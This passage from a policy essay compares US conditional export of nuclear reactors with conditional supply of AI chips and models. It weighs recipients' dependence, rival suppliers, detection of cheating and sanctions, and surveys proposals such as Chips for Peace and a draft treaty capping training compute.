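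A buyer may also want a reactor partly for its military potential. Gilinsky and Sokolski (2018) criticised the pro-nuclear campaigner Michael Shellenberger for suggesting that American exporters should treat this potential as a selling point. Shellenberger held that a nuclear power plant deters a country's enemies because it brings the country closer to a bomb. A customer who bought a reactor for this reason would be a poor candidate for conditional supply, because it would want the option to break the conditions.

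Demand for AI is strong in the Gulf. The UAE agreed to match its spending on the Abu Dhabi project with investment in the United States, and G42 removed Huawei equipment to become an acceptable partner. G42's decision is the clearest evidence so far that the prospect of AI supply can change a recipient's behaviour. But G42 removed the equipment before most of the chips arrived, when it still had a strong reason to comply. Nobody can yet tell how it would behave once it had enough chips.

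Malta has less at stake than Taiwan did. If OpenAI withdrew its subscriptions, people would lose a useful tool but could buy another, and the government would be politically embarrassed but would not face a power shortage. The threat will be more serious for any state that comes to run its hospitals or tax collection on a hosted model. That state's government will have good reason to arrange a substitute before a dispute begins, which Taiwan could not easily do for electricity.

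The benefits and dangers of AI are also harder to separate than those of nuclear power. A model that helps a power company's engineers find and repair flaws in their software can help an attacker find the same flaws. A recipient may want the strongest model for the same ability that worries the supplier.

### Whether another supplier offers easier terms

The United States has lost most of its former position in the reactor trade. Miller, citing Daniel Poneman, reports that about 60 reactors were under construction worldwide in 2017 and that American vendors had won only four export sales. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy that March. Russia had become the dominant exporter, and South Korea and France were also important.

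A customer that dislikes American terms can buy elsewhere, but rival suppliers have adopted one of the most important of those terms. In 2017, all five main reactor-exporting countries belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as did 11 of the 12 countries that made fuel for light-water reactors, the usual kind of power reactor. Since 1992 the Group's guidelines have called for comprehensive safeguards on the recipient's nuclear activities. The United States had made this a condition of its own exports in 1978.

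China supplied enrichment or reprocessing technology to Algeria, Iran and Pakistan, and in the early 1980s it gave Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for a few bombs. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and has since exported less sensitive technology, although it still trades with Pakistan. Russia has a better record in this respect. It has long taken back spent fuel from the reactors it supplies, which leaves the customer with less material to reprocess.

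A Belfer Center policy brief based on Miller's work warns that the decline of the American nuclear industry weakens the leverage that has kept energy programmes peaceful. Miller wants the United States to revive its exports but stop insisting on the gold standard, which the Emirates accepted, because customers can buy from Russia without it. He thinks Washington can discourage enrichment more quietly, through diplomacy and the threat of sanctions. *The US Role in Global Nuclear Energy Market*, in Issues in Science and Technology, is less confident that more American exports would raise standards. It points out that Russia and China also want to avoid accidents and the spread of weapons, and have joined most of the same agreements.

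The United States has a much stronger position in AI chips than in reactors. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips used to train and run large models, and its main foreign competitor, Huawei, has struggled to make enough for customers in China. But the US position depends on allies, because Taiwan makes most of the chips and the Netherlands supplies the machines that print them. American conditions on chip exports can therefore restrain recipients as long as these partners support them.

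American companies also make the most capable models, but their lead is much shorter than in chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped development on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. For some tasks the difference may already be negligible. In Anthropic's own test, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws as Fable 5, though one narrow task is weak evidence of the overall gap.

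Russian reactor suppliers still require payment and safeguards, but a state can use a published Chinese model without paying for it or accepting inspections. If the six-month estimate is right, a state that switched to one after losing access to an American model would be using something about as good as the American models of six months earlier.

The United States has a small share of reactor exports, but its competitors accept a common minimum of safeguards. In AI, it leads in both chips and models, but suppliers have no equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to stop a competitor from offering the same customer a model without conditions. American terms for models can therefore be only slightly more demanding than the best free alternative justifies, unless the models come with chips that the recipient cannot get elsewhere.

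### Whether the supplier would notice

A nuclear energy programme attracts attention because the country buys equipment from foreign companies, which intelligence agencies can watch or infiltrate, and builds large plants that are visible from above. Miller tested whether this made weapons programmes harder to hide, using declassified American intelligence assessments, 60 of which concerned countries that were seeking weapons at the time.

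| American assessment of the weapons programme | Country with an energy programme | Country without one |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated its progress | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Overestimated its progress | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Judged it about right | 37.1% | 33.3% |

American analysts missed much less when a country had a nuclear energy programme, but they were hardly more accurate overall because they exaggerated more often. Their suspicion may still deter a government from cheating, since it can expect to be suspected early, but it can also cause trouble for a government that has done less than outsiders believe. The figures may also be skewed, because the US government decides which assessments to release and may prefer to keep its worst mistakes secret.

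The attention that a civil nuclear programme attracts mainly affects countries that use the programme as cover for weapons work. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to secret enrichment. A Central Intelligence Agency report in 1983 found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that the country would need a foreign reactor to build a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq was probably within a few years of a crude weapon when the Gulf War ended its programme. Israel and North Korea also built reactors for plutonium without a civil power programme, and American intelligence learned of the reactors' purpose late.

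In the AI trade, the limits of inspection are most serious where a local company owns the chips. A government could also use the partnership for ordinary work and do forbidden work elsewhere, running a downloaded model on smuggled chips. This would resemble Iraq's choice after 1981. A published model would make it easier by saving most of the cost of training, but the conspicuous amount of electricity a large cluster needs would make it harder.

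### What the recipient would lose

The risk of discovery deters a country only if discovery leads to a penalty, and countries with nuclear energy programmes were more likely to be penalised. Miller found that the United States imposed nonproliferation sanctions on these countries in 29 percent of the years in which they sought nuclear weapons, compared with 8.9 percent for countries without such programmes. Countries with energy programmes also had more to lose, because sanctions could cut off the fuel and equipment their power stations relied on.

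Taiwan is the clearest example. In 1977, the United States demanded changes to Taiwan's nuclear programme. According to an account that Miller quotes, most of the Taiwanese officials who met to decide on a response thought Taiwan had to agree, because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

South Korea faced the same pressure from two suppliers. The United States threatened to end nuclear trade, and Canada threatened to withhold reactors unless South Korea agreed not to build a reprocessing plant. Both Taiwan and South Korea gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, though Taiwan's research reactor worried American officials again in the 1980s.

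Sweden came to depend on American nuclear supplies almost by accident. Its planners had wanted to produce electricity and obtain plutonium for weapons as a by-product. But the planned reactors used American heavy water, which Sweden had promised to use peacefully, and a reprocessing plant would not have been economic for civil use until 1975. By 1963 Swedish officials had also concluded that light-water reactors would be cheaper. These needed enriched fuel from the United States, which kept the price low partly to encourage such choices. The fuel came with American inspections, so a decision made largely on cost also made it harder for Sweden to build a bomb.

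These three countries were friendly to the United States, and Miller calls them fairly easy cases for his argument. Taiwan and South Korea also depended on American military protection, which American officials threatened to withdraw, so it is impossible to say how much the threat to their fuel supply alone would have influenced them. In Sweden, domestic opposition to a bomb was among the other considerations that mattered.

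The penalty failed to restrain other countries. The United States never threatened France with sanctions. South Africa expected sanctions to continue because of apartheid even if it gave up its weapons programme, so it had little to gain by stopping. India and Pakistan faced sanctions in the late 1970s, but the United States waived them when other foreign-policy aims seemed more important. A cut-off restrains a recipient only if the recipient believes that the supplier will impose it, and will lift it once the offence ends.

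The same doubt applies to the Gulf. The Emirates hosts American forces and has promised large investments in the United States. An administration that discovered a minor diversion of chips might prefer a private warning to a public break. Emirati officials could reasonably expect this, but they could not be sure of it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Fable 5 although no foreign government had broken a promise. This showed that the department was willing to use its power, but it was a poor way to encourage good behaviour, because governments that had kept their word still lost the service.

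Besides cutting off AI, Washington can threaten to withhold weapons, military protection or access to American banks. It used financial sanctions this way before the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Such threats matter more to a recipient than losing access to a chatbot. But Washington could make them without any AI deal, so if a recipient yielded to them, that would not show that the AI conditions had worked.

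### Proposals for conditional AI supply

The Gulf deals ask recipients mainly to protect American technology from third parties. Some researchers have designed arrangements that would ask for more.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. As Hatz (2025) summarises the plan in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of AI widely, and restricting non-members' access to chips and other essential inputs. Chips would be the reward for joining, as reactors were in the 1950s. Unlike Atoms for Peace, the plan would also oblige the supplier to regulate its own most dangerous work. Recipients might then accept limits more readily, because they would not be giving up work that the supplier continued without restraint.

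A proposed Secure Chips Agreement is closer to the NPT. A new International AI Agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. The rules would have to cover all frontier development in the country, including work on chips from elsewhere, just as the comprehensive safeguards required by Section 123 cover more than American goods. The agency does not exist, and creating it could take years or decades. Until then, any chip-exporting country could decide for itself which customers were safe.

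Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with extreme risks from AI, have drafted the most restrictive of these plans. They want to stop anyone from creating superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, until developers know how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

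These limits are very low. At the rate assumed earlier for the AI Diffusion Rule's quotas, 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month. If the Emirates received the reported maximum of 500,000 chips in a year and could use them all together, they would reach it in less than an hour and a half. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted number of operations. The proposed ban would start at one-hundredth of the threshold at which the Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export a model's weights.

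The draft addresses each weakness in the bargain more directly than the existing deals do. Countries that joined could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Because China would be a joint leader, a recipient could not simply turn to it for easier terms. Members would locate existing chips, gather large numbers of them in monitored sites and track new ones from the factory. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and the coalition could disrupt a dangerous project as a last resort.

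Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Under the draft, the United States would also give up its lead in AI, which is the opposite of the American AI Exports Program's purpose. The draft's thresholds, like any limit on training operations, would need regular revision.

The three plans face the same practical problem as the early nuclear trade. Supplying chips before inspections are ready would win customers but give them the means to cheat, while waiting would leave the market to competitors. In the 1950s the United States supplied first and tightened its terms later. Its early exports included heavy water for India's CIRUS reactor, which produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test.

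### Objections to the nuclear analogy

Many researchers doubt that we can learn much about AI from nuclear history. Hatz examined 43 works that draw on the nuclear experience and collected the usual objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, and private companies do much of the research. Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and its development is fast and difficult to predict.

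The objection about narrow military uses is weaker against a comparison with Section 123 agreements than against one with arms control, because the agreements govern reactors and fuel. Like AI, these have large civil benefits and are sold by private companies. Part of the objection still matters, because nuclear suppliers can let a country have nuclear electricity without giving it enrichment technology, whereas AI companies cannot remove everything dangerous from a model and keep it generally useful.

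Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. From nuclear history, researchers can take precise terms for rivalry and deterrence, learn which policies failed, and see that governments once seriously discussed radical plans such as international ownership of dangerous nuclear facilities. She thinks it is also useful to discover that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

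This is a good reason to study the comparison, but a weaker reason to copy nuclear policy. If similarities support a proposal and differences count as lessons, no evidence could show that the analogy is useless. Someone who wants to sell chips on nuclear-style conditions has to show that those conditions would work, which requires the recipient to remain dependent and the supplier to be able to detect a breach.

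Another criticism is that a group of advanced countries that controls chips could unfairly divide the world into those that may develop AI and those that may only use it, much as critics say the nuclear system does. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz discusses, compare the American Baruch Plan of 1946 with the NPT. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The NPT succeeded two decades later, when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and had a common interest in stopping others from acquiring them.

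Boudreaux and colleagues think a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like and see a benefit in mutual restraint. The suppliers' common rules for reactors grew out of a shared interest in restraint, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on them during the Cold War. The United States and China agreed to begin an AI dialogue in September 2026, but they have not agreed on which models or chips both should refuse to sell.
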